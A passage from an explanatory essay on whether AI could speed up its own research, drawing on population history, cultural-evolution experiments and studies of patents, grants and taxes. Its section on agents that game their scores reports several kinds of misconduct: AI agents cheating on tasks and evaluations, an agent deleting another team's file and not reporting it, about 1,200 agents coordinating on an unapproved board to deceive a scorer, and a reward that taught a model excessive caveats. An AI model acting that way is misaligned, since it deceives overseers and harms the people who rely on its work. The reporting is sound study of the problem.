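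Better taste also matters for the 15% threshold because it gets more progress out of each experiment. If AI directed experiments that made up half of all research spending, a doubling every 4.6 points would add roughly 7.5% per point. Together with the existing 9%, that would be just enough for a self-sustaining loop. Adding the two figures may count some gains twice, because engineers who say Claude makes them four times as productive may already be including its help in choosing experiments.

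### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat AI as having a single level of ability, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may improve much faster at optimising algorithms than at the broader skills most of the economy needs.

Something similar could happen within AI research. Some code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, so AI can at most double its speed. If AI helps mainly with such work, progress could speed up for a while and then stall until AI also improved the slower parts of the research.

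The models also tend to assume that a better algorithm helps equally at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that many past improvements helped mainly in large training runs. If this is true of algorithms in general, a company with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their companies kept scaling up training, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for algorithms that work at smaller scales.

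Holding the number of chips fixed leaves out a feedback loop that favours acceleration. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the one inside the laboratory, but a company can benefit from it well before AI has a visible effect on national output.

Institutions enter these models only through λ and the share of tasks left to people, and no equation explains when a company or government would decide to change either one. Cunningham and colleagues take the decision to automate research as given in their model and list it among the things future work should explain.

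The missing data includes how AI companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. No company has yet run a research programme with millions of agents, so current accounts can't show how much coordination would suffer at that scale.

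## Did past progress come from cleverer people or from larger, better-connected societies?

Human societies have grown from scattered bands to billions of connected people, so their history offers evidence about how population size and contact affect invention. This evidence is hard to interpret because ability, population size and contact usually change together. A city has more people than a village and more conversation between them, and it also attracts talented people from elsewhere. A good test needs a case where one of these factors changes while the others stay roughly the same.

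### Population and the pace of technology

An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large should produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines this idea with Malthus's assumption that technology limits how many people the land can feed. Together they imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth keeps speeding up.

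The historical record roughly fits Kremer's model. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, world population rose about 750-fold, from 4 million to 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2%. Population growth has slowed since then because people have fewer children as they get richer. Kremer's estimates also suggest that λ, the exponent on research input in the research equation, was about 1 or higher over this period, although he advises treating them with caution. But technology also increases population in his model, and writing, trade and cities spread over the same millennia, so the long-run trend alone can't show that larger populations caused the inventions.

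Kremer therefore looked for regions that had lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded several land bridges, and the regions on either side had almost no contact until about 1500. If larger populations invent more, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have developed the most advanced technology.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in Kremer's model |
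|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. If land area made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 24. Kremer also includes Flinders Island, which lowers the chance to 1 in 120. The island, near Tasmania, covers 680 square kilometres, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

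The flooding had nothing to do with anyone's ability, which makes it a better test than comparing cities with villages. But Kremer assumes that people in the different regions were equally able, without measuring it. With only four or five regions, other explanations are also hard to rule out, such as larger landmasses having more plants and animals worth domesticating. And the model predicts a population density for the Americas about six times too low.

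Even if Kremer is right that larger populations invent more, exceptional people may still matter a great deal. In his model, a larger population invents more because it contains more people "lucky or smart enough" to have new ideas, so part of the benefit could come from having more geniuses.

### Tasmania

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a mechanism that doesn't need geniuses. In his model, everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a lucky mistake or experiment occasionally produces a better one, which the next generation then copies. The more learners there are, the better the best copy is likely to be. The average skill changes in each generation by

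−(copying loss) + (variety) × (0.577 + ln N)

Copying loss is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, and variety is how widely learners' results differ. Suppose the copying loss is 8 and the variety is 1. A group with 4,000 learners gains 0.87 units of skill per generation, while a group with 800 loses 0.74. Skill stays level at about 1,670 learners. Skills that are harder to copy need more learners, so a shrinking population should lose its most difficult skills and keep the easy ones.

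Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and he estimated that perhaps 800 of them would have been learning any given skill. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years.

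Since this compares Tasmanians with their own ancestors, a difference in inborn ability is an unlikely explanation. Climate is a more serious alternative, since some archaeologists think the missing tools were not worth having in Tasmania's conditions. Henrich replied with the example of Tierra del Fuego, where people hunted similar animals in an even colder maritime climate. They had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. There were also at least twice as many of them, and they exchanged ideas with larger groups to the north.

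Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute the archaeological evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that bone points, which are made by breaking a long bone and grinding the end, are the only artefact Tasmanians definitely stopped making. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy canoes, which are more difficult to produce. If they are right, Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

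Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference if everyone learns this way. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered that the original model already allows for this. If people copy a parent 90% of the time and the best expert 10% of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the break-even population stays the same. This answers the theoretical objection but does not defend the Tasmanian case, which they left for a separate paper. The critics responded again in *Reply to Henrich et al*, calling the Tasmanian effect a red herring in the subtitle.

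### Islands, farmers and hunter-gatherers

Researchers have compared population with technology in many societies besides Tasmania. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Two found that larger populations had more complex technology. Of the other six, four found a link only with environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run out. Henrich's side replies that the number of people who share knowledge matters, rather than the census population, and a small band may learn from a wide network of neighbours. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory very hard to refute wherever nobody recorded who was in contact with whom.

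Islands are useful for this reason, since the sea limits contact and ethnographers often noted how much contact each society had. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfishing tools of ten island societies around the time Europeans arrived. They counted the kinds of tool and scored how complicated each one was. In examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a baited crab trap scored 16 because it had 16 working parts. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71.

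The sample of ten societies is small, and tool variety rose much less than population. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five and a half times as many kinds of tool. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reported the second positive result, from a larger sample of 40 small farming and herding societies. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of kinds of food-getting tool and 39% in the total number of parts. The pattern is less clear among hunter-gatherers, and in 2023 *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* still described the hypothesis as highly debated.

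Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither positive study accounted for specialisation. A large society can support full-time blacksmiths and canoe-builders, who get better through practice, and this would produce the same correlation even if Henrich's copying mechanism had no effect. The distinction matters to archaeologists, but it matters much less for whether progress came from cleverer people or larger societies, because specialisation is also a benefit of a large society. Vaesen and colleagues do not propose differences in intelligence between groups as an alternative explanation.

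A mathematical model in *Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution* may explain why the results are so mixed. In Henrich's equation, each learner can choose whom to copy from the whole population. When learners know only a realistic number of people, the size of their network and the accuracy of their copying usually matter much more than the total population. Population size then has a noticeable effect only if innovations are very rare.

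### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain in which individuals are the neurons. New ideas come from luck, small improvements and combining previously separate ideas. How often this happens depends on how many people each person can learn from, how accurately they learn, and how much people's ideas and methods vary.

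Their historical examples are inconclusive. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus and travelling among islands. Such cases show that somebody else would probably have made the discovery, but they don't show that ability was unimportant, since Wallace was an unusually able naturalist. Cities produce more patents per person as they grow, which also fits the theory, but this may be partly because inventive people move to cities.

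Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who can learn from whom. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three independent sets of experiments in which each "generation" of participants learned a difficult task from earlier participants. Groups improved more over the generations when each learner could see several people's work. Learners mostly copied the best performer but also borrowed from the next best. One experiment started with experts and then limited how many people each newcomer could learn from. Skill fell faster and settled at a lower level when newcomers had fewer teachers.

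Having more people to learn from does not always improve technology. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. The planes improved over the generations only when participants saw a single design, and those participants did about as well as people who practised alone. Participants who saw more designs had better planes available to copy, but may have had too much to remember.

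Too much contact can also make everyone think alike. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked people to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, the participants were 144 students in Montpellier. They worked in groups of six, and each student had 72 attempts. Good combinations unlocked better ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies required the third ingredient from each.

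In half the groups, all six members could see one another's remedies after every attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and members of one pair only occasionally visited another.

| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Three pairs with visits |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

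The fully connected groups did better at first because everyone quickly copied whoever was ahead. But copying put everyone in a group on the same path, and on average the groups stopped improving their remedy by attempt 35. The separated pairs often took different paths and could combine their discoveries when visits began.

This is good evidence about contact, since the groups had the same number of people and similar ability. But the result depends heavily on the puzzle. Derex and Boyd designed theirs so that nobody could finish it without combining two paths, and they note that better-connected groups did better in an earlier experiment with a different kind of puzzle. Copying was also effortless in Derex and Boyd's experiment, whereas small isolated groups outside the laboratory tend to lose skills, so they expect a middling amount of contact to work best in practice. Derex, Perreault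 and Boyd found this in a computer model in *Divide and conquer* (2018). In another model, described in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, average performance also peaked at a middling number of links. Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still so sparsely connected that more contact would help them.

### When the First World War divided science

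Paper planes and virtual remedies are very different from scientific research, but economists have also studied a loss of contact among working scientists, caused by the First World War. The war split scientists into two camps that could not easily read each other's journals, and Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for years afterwards.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on the newest foreign research with those who had relied on the newest research from home. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work than the others. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

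The comparison follows the same scientists before and after the break, so their ability hardly changed. It would be misleading if the fields that relied more on foreign work were also disrupted more by the war for another reason, such as their usefulness to the army. Even so, this is probably the best evidence that contact affects the output of real research.

The same evidence also suggests that outstanding individual work matters. Output fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as among those who had relied on the top 3%, and the most able scientists lost the most output in absolute terms. Contact seems to have been valuable largely because it gave good scientists access to the best work, so a well-connected society with little excellent work to share would have gained less from it.

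### What exceptional people add

Differences in talent seem to matter even among exceptional mathematics students. *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point on the test, which is marked out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics publications later in life and 4.5% more citations. This suggests that Muthukrishna went too far when he said in an LSE press release, *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart".

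The same data show how much surroundings matter. Participants from low-income countries later published about a third less than participants from rich countries with the same score, a gap as large as that between students whose scores differed by well over ten points. Agarwal and Gaule come closer than most researchers to measuring ability separately from opportunity, but teenagers' scores also reflect coaching. Individual output is also an imperfect guide to total progress, because if one mathematician hadn't proved a theorem, another might have a year later.

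The deaths of leading scientists test whether others can replace them. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly or while still active. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The fall was no larger for co-authors who worked nearby or had collaborated often, which suggests that it came mostly from losing the scientist's ideas.

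The wider field can gain, however. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen, examined 452 such deaths. Afterwards, the star's collaborators published fewer papers in the field, but outsiders published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The outsiders drew on different earlier work and seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive. A star's death removes both a gifted scientist and a powerful gatekeeper, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of ability. They do suggest that a very able person at the centre of a field can reduce the variety of ideas that researchers try.

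All this evidence concerns differences between people, which are small compared with those between species. Across birds and primates, species with larger brains innovate more often, according to the review *Animal and human innovation*. Muthukrishna and Henrich's theory also requires clever ancestors, since social learning is of little use until somebody has discovered something worth copying. History therefore gives good reason to credit most of the last ten thousand years of progress to larger, better-connected societies, but it contains no example of a society whose members all became several times more intelligent.

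### From human societies to AI agents

AI agents start with much of what humans have written down, and a company can run very large numbers of them. In Kremer's model, more people meant more inventions, which made it possible to feed more people. This loop weakened when richer families chose to have fewer children, and Kremer notes that without that fall in birth rates, his equations would eventually produce an infinite population. A richer AI company can buy more chips and run more agents, so his evidence can support a forecast of explosive growth, provided that agents contribute new ideas as people do.

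Henrich's equation shows why this condition matters. Copying a model's file loses nothing, so the copying loss is zero. Among 800 learners with a variety of 1, skill then rises by 7.3 units per round. If agents differ from one another only half as much as people do, it takes about 1.1 million of them to achieve the same gain, because the gain is proportional to variety but grows only with the logarithm of the number of learners. The figures are illustrative, but in this model extra copies are a poor substitute for variety. However, a round of human learning takes a generation, while a round among agents may take an hour, so even small gains per round could add up to very rapid progress.

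The same problem would affect separated teams like those of Derex and Boyd. If three pairs of people choose between two paths at random, all three take the same path a quarter of the time. If the pairs are copies of a model that picks path A nine times out of ten, all three take the same path 73% of the time, so separating them achieves little. But a company can order one team to follow path B or give it a different model, and it can decide when the teams exchange results. Human scientists choose their own topics and read one another's papers, so nobody can arrange a whole field like this. Agents may also be less prone to the overload that seems to have hampered the paper-plane makers.

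Some variety comes from accidents in the physical world. Percy Spencer found the basis for the microwave oven when radar equipment melted the chocolate bar in his pocket, and Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber after some of it touched a hot stove. Agents that work only from written records will miss most such accidents. This is a reason to expect slower progress in chemistry or engineering than in AI research, where the experiments run on computers and an agent can examine every unexpected result.

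## How far do incentives and institutions change the rate of invention?

Even people who can learn from one another need a reason to spend years on something that may fail, and someone has to support them in the meantime. Governments try to help with patents, grants and taxes. These policies can change the rate of invention, its direction (which problems inventors choose), or both. For example, a new law might lead to more inventions in weaving and fewer in telescopes without raising the total.

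Rich countries tend to have both good courts and many engineers, which makes it hard to separate their effects on invention. The best studies therefore rely on a rule that changed, or differed between places, for reasons unrelated to how inventive the people there were.

### Patents at two world fairs

In the simplest economic models, longer patents mean more profit and therefore more inventions, so a country without patents should have almost no inventions. Patent counts cannot test this, because such a country has no patents to count. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser, 2003) instead uses the catalogues of world fairs held in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. The catalogues list both patented and unpatented inventions, selected by committees that admitted fewer than a third of applicants.

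Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, yet it sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants to the London fair, second only to Belgium's 117. It also won the third-highest number of top medals per person. Denmark, which had only rudimentary patent protection, sent 37 per million, the median. A country's population and whether it hosted the fair predicted its number of exhibits better than the length of its patents did.

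Patent laws had a much clearer effect on what people invented. Scientific instruments made up a quarter of the London exhibits from countries without patents, but at most a seventh of those from countries with patents. Instrument makers could keep their methods secret, whereas a competitor could buy a machine and work out how to copy it. About 10% of the instruments shown in London had patents, compared with nearly 40% of the manufacturing machinery. After the Netherlands abolished patents for political reasons in 1869, food processing rose from 11% to 37% of Dutch exhibits.

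The result for the number of inventions is less secure than that for their direction. Only three countries lacked patents, all of them small, and their firms could legally copy foreign inventions. Switzerland may have benefited from patents in Britain and France. If so, the world could not have done equally well without patents. But most British inventors did not use patents either. Moser (2012) later found that 89% of the British exhibits in 1851 were unpatented.

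Changing a patent law can also encourage invention by reducing barriers to competitors. Donges and Selgert (2022) found that German states had more exhibits at world fairs after they adopted Prussia's patent law, which allowed more competition and let knowledge spread more freely.

### Two years of rights over human genes

Patents and similar rights reward the first inventor but can hinder the next one. The sequencing of the human genome is an unusually good test of this, because a private company, Celera, briefly held rights over some genes and not others. Celera was formed in 1998 to compete with the publicly funded Human Genome Project. It published a draft of the genome in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. When Celera had sequenced a gene first, companies had to negotiate a licence with it for any commercial discovery based on that gene until the public project sequenced the gene too.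 The public project had covered all of these genes by 2003.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) covers 27,882 genes, including 1,682 over which Celera held rights. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of the Celera genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories used about 3% of the Celera genes in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

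Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with. Williams therefore tested whether research on the same gene increased once Celera's rights ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer did worse than those it held briefly. Among Celera's genes, signs of a gene's likely value did not predict when the public project would reach it. Williams estimated from these comparisons that the rights reduced later research and products by about 20–30%. The rights had lasted two years at most, and everyone knew in advance that they would end, yet the effect was still visible six years later.

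If a diagnostic test is worth making, Celera and the company that wants to make it should both gain from a licence, but negotiating takes time and money, and some deals fail as a result. Williams cites a similar result for genetically engineered mice, where removing the chemical company DuPont's rights increased citations to papers on the affected mice by 20–40% relative to papers on other mice.

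Celera may still have done more good than harm. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved its target to 2003 after Celera entered the race, and many observers credit the competition. If the prospect of selling gene data brought the whole genome forward by two years, that could outweigh the harm from temporarily restricting 6% of it. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment might have kept the benefit without the harm. For instance, a government could have bought Celera's rights and released the genes immediately.

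### Rewards that arrive too soon

Patents also favour research that finishes quickly. Drug companies usually apply for a patent before they test a drug on patients, and the patent expires 20 years after the application, however long the tests take. A company has 12 years of protected sales if its drug reaches the market 8 years after the application, but only 3 if it takes 17 years.

Trials of treatments for late-stage cancer are shorter than trials of early treatment or prevention. Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, find that private companies do too little of the longer research, and many lives appear to be lost as a result. Possible causes are the fixed length of patents and impatience within companies. Governments could redesign patents, subsidise the neglected research or let trials use an earlier sign of success than survival, such as a shrinking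 tumour. The last option would shorten trials by years, but companies might then develop drugs that shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

Research grants can create similar pressure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funded a defined project for a few years and based renewal largely on results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funded a person for five years at a time, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review.

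The study compared 73 HHMI investigators with several hundred other scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. HHMI funding was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. HHMI investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before joining. One would expect more successes and more failures if the funding led people to take risks.

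HHMI did not choose scientists at random, though, and its selectors may have noticed promise that earlier publications did not show. It also paid generously. For both reasons, the 96% is better read as an upper estimate of the effect of patience alone.

### Taxes and wartime research

Patents and grants reward particular inventions or projects, while taxes change what all inventors can keep. Ufuk Akcigit, John Grigsby, Tom Nicholas and Stefanie Stantcheva found in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2022) that higher taxes on people and companies reduced the number of patents in an American state but not their average quality. A rise of one percentage point cut patents by roughly 4–6%, depending on the tax.

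Some of the missing inventors had moved to another state, so the effect on the whole country must have been smaller than the effect on a single state. A national tax could still drive inventors abroad, but moving to another country is harder than moving to another state.

Governments can also pay for research directly and choose its subject. During the Second World War, the American government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) issued thousands of contracts for work on radar, medicines and weapons. It chose the problems centrally but left most of the research to universities and companies. In *America, Jump-Started*, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023) found that places that did more of this research became centres of invention in the same fields and had more new high-tech businesses. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, and American invention as a whole shifted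 towards the technologies OSRD had funded.

These results are stronger evidence about where Americans invented and what they invented than about how much they invented in total. A scientist who worked on radar in Massachusetts might otherwise have invented something else in Ohio. The war also made people willing to accept long hours, secrecy and government direction, and that willingness would be hard to reproduce in peacetime.

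The largest proportional increases during the war came from producing more of things that already existed. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but in early 1942 American doctors had barely enough to treat a few patients. The government then shared what companies learned about making it, helped pay for factories and guaranteed demand. American output rose more than three hundredfold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945, but biologists did not become hundreds of times better at discovering antibiotics.

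### Exploring and scaling up

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey builds a general theory on this difference in *How Progress Ends* (2025). He argues that decentralised systems are better at exploring, because many independent people can try ideas that most experts reject. Centralised ones are better at scaling up, because an authority that knows what it wants can set a standard and move money and workers quickly. A country can therefore do well at one stage and then stall because its institutions do not suit the next.

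Independent funders help with exploration because they give an unusual idea more chances to be funded. If each funder has a 90% chance of rejecting a strange but excellent idea, the idea has a 10% chance of getting money when there is one funder and a 65% chance when there are ten who judge independently. Most of that advantage disappears if all ten listen to the same adviser.

Frey's test case is the Soviet Union. In the 1930s its planners could see what modern industry looked like in America, and they modelled the steelworks at Magnitogorsk on a plant in Gary, Indiana. By Western estimates, the Soviet economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1950s, but by only about 2% in the early 1980s. There was less left to copy by then, and progress increasingly depended on electronics, where nobody knew in advance which designs would succeed. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy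 IBM's System/360 computers, which committed much of its computer industry to a foreign design that was already several years old.

Incentives inside factories made things worse. Managers were often better off changing nothing, because they earned bonuses for meeting output targets and installing a new process could halt production for weeks. If the process worked, the planners could raise the next target.

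The Soviet case fits Frey's theory but doesn't prove it. Growth may also have slowed because the country ran short of spare farm labour and spent heavily on weapons, and it slowed in Japan and western Europe too as they caught up with America. The Soviet state could explore new technologies when it made them a priority, as when it launched the first satellite. Some of its best work was in aircraft design, which was less centralised than the rest of the system because it had competing bureaus.

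An AI company with a million research agents still has only one owner deciding which ideas get chips. On Frey's theory, it should be excellent at scaling up a known method but worse at noticing when that method has stopped yielding much progress. The company can set aside chips for unpopular ideas, and testing an algorithm costs far less than building a steelworks. But if copies of one model judge all the proposals, the company is close to the single funder in the calculation.

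### When established interests can stop an invention

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Aghion and Peter Howitt, focuses more on the people who lose from new technology. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he observes that no society has stayed at the forefront of invention for long. Successful technologies create groups with skills and equipment to protect, and if these groups gain enough political power, they can block newer technologies.

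One of his examples is Hans Spaichl, a coppersmith in sixteenth-century Nuremberg who improved the lathe. The city council first rewarded him. But the metal turners' guild objected to the lathe because it worked well, and the council, apparently under the guild's influence, then tried to stop him from selling it outside his own craft and threatened to imprison anyone who sold it.

Mokyr thinks Europe escaped this trap partly because it was divided into many competing states. Inventors and thinkers silenced by one ruler could often move to another state, and a ruler who suppressed a useful machine risked falling behind. The British government also sided with the inventors, sending thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

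This kind of history does not yield an estimate like Williams's 20–30%. Historians can find inventions that guilds blocked, but not the ones that nobody attempted because a guild would have blocked them. They also cannot observe how Europe would have developed under a single emperor. Still, Mokyr describes progress in a field stopping altogether, which studies of small policy changes cannot reveal.

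Guilds and their modern equivalents, like most obstacles outside the laboratory, matter less for AI research. The most likely opponents of a better training algorithm are inside the company, such as a team whose project it would make obsolete. If AI agents do the research, that team may include few people.

### Tens of percent and multiples

Most of the well-measured effects on the amount of invention are in the tens of percent. These include the effects of rights over genes and mice, and the effect of HHMI funding on the total number of papers. Only the effect of HHMI funding on the number of top papers comes close to a doubling. Effects on the direction of invention can be larger. The share of Dutch inventions that were in food, for example, more than tripled. The clearest severalfold increases, such as the one in penicillin output, come from scaling up something that already existed.

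The difference in the rate of invention between a working system of research and none could easily be a large multiple, even if changing a single rule matters only by tens of percent. Williams compared genes in a country where all the scientists had universities, journals and courts. The Swiss inventors Moser studied had no patents, but they had customers, enforceable contracts and neighbours to learn from. A study that changes one rule and leaves everything else in place is almost no evidence of what would happen if everything else disappeared. A large multiple would show up in comparisons of whole countries, but those are the hardest to interpret.

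If bad incentives slow research by a constant percentage, they delay an intelligence explosion but don't prevent it. Suppose they permanently slow an AI company's progress by 30%. In the research equation, this lowers δ by 30% and leaves λ and φ unchanged. With λ = 0.9 and φ = 0.3, ten doublings of algorithm quality would take 8.3 years instead of 5.8, but each doubling would still be quicker than the last. To prevent an explosion, the percentage lost has to grow as the company adds agents or its models improve.

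### Researchers who need no pay

Taxes on companies and rules that determine who can profit from a discovery still matter when AI agents do the research, because the company running the agents has to pay for chips and electricity, and its investors want a return. Personal income taxes, however, cannot change how much an agent works or where, and the risk of losing a grant does not influence it.

Like Moser's instrument makers, AI companies can keep their methods secret, because customers can use a model without learning how the company trained it. Weak patents would therefore probably do little to slow research on AI algorithms, just as the lack of patents did little to hold back Swiss instrument makers. But secrecy hurts competitors, who can't license or build on improvements they don't know about. Celera, by contrast, published its gene sequences and offered to license them. If secrecy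 between AI companies is as harmful as Celera's rights were, it reduces follow-on innovation by tens of percent, though employees who change companies carry some of the secrets with them.

Outside AI research, companies still need to recover the cost of trials and factories. If AI made designing a drug almost free, trials would make up even more of the total cost, and a company with a thousand promising candidates would still have a reason to begin with those it could test fastest. The distortion Budish and his co-authors found would then affect far more ideas. AI agents could help with part of Celera's problem by drafting and negotiating licences cheaply, but they could not make the two sides agree on a price.

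AI training also rewards quick results. Developers improve an agent by rewarding success on practice tasks, which is cheapest when the tasks are short and a computer can score them. An agent trained this way gets plenty of practice at passing tests but very little at pursuing an idea that looks bad for a year. HHMI's scientists already cared about their subject, so HHMI could simply give them more time. A developer who gives an agent more time also has to train it to use that time well.

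### Agents that game their scores

In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan measured output in tons. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where an agent scores well without doing the work, for instance by changing the test that checks its program instead of fixing the program.

Employers have long dealt with this problem by weakening the incentive. If a school cannot measure good teaching, it can pay teachers a fixed salary and rely partly on their professional pride. Developers have less room to do this, because training by reward is one of the main ways they teach an agent skills. They can also train a model on descriptions of good conduct, but the two kinds of training may conflict.

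The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test and gives results for more of the 20 models. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

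| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between developers suggest that training capable agents does not inevitably lead to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheats much less than Claude Opus 5, so developers seem able to reduce the problem. The exact figures are uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

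Even the lowest cheating rate matters in a long project. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, a chain of 100 tasks has a 55% chance of containing at least one instance. At 4.1%, the chance is above 98%. Real projects may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, which would lower these figures. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents meet them many times a day in ordinary work.

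A company can catch much of this cheating by repeating experiments. If it repeats one experiment in five, it can run about 17% fewer new ones with the same chips. If it repeats every experiment, it can run half as many new ones. These losses are comparable to those from patents and taxes. Undetected cheating could cause larger losses, because a false result can shape the next model and every experiment that relies on it.

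An experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic shows why research agents may be especially prone to cheating. They trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), the model then cheated on other graded tasks but still refused harmful requests from ordinary users. It complied with harmful requests only when the prompt said it would be graded and it could clearly see a grader. This is less reassuring for an automated researcher than for a chatbot, because much of AI research consists of trying to raise a score.

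Good coordination can make the problem worse when it serves the wrong goal. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity test. Faisal describes them as looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They divided the work and shared results, as a company would want a research team to do.

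Faulty rewards have already interrupted AI development. In February 2026, Anthropic found that a model in training had learned to add too many caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty scored them higher. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training. *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (Xataka, 2026) reports that by spring Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its software and staff could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, and its review found problems in more than 10% of its training environments.

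Delays of three days and a month are small compared with a decade of drug trials. But they arose because the number of tasks grew faster than the company's ability to check them, so the delays could grow along with the research. That depends on whether AI systems get better at checking rewards as quickly as they get better at exploiting them.

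## How much is gained from many researchers, or many AI agents, working at once?

As a company adds AI agents, more work goes into dividing up tasks, checking and passing on results, and fitting the pieces together. Managers of human projects have struggled with this work for decades, and researchers have recently begun to measure it in teams of agents.

### Brooks's law

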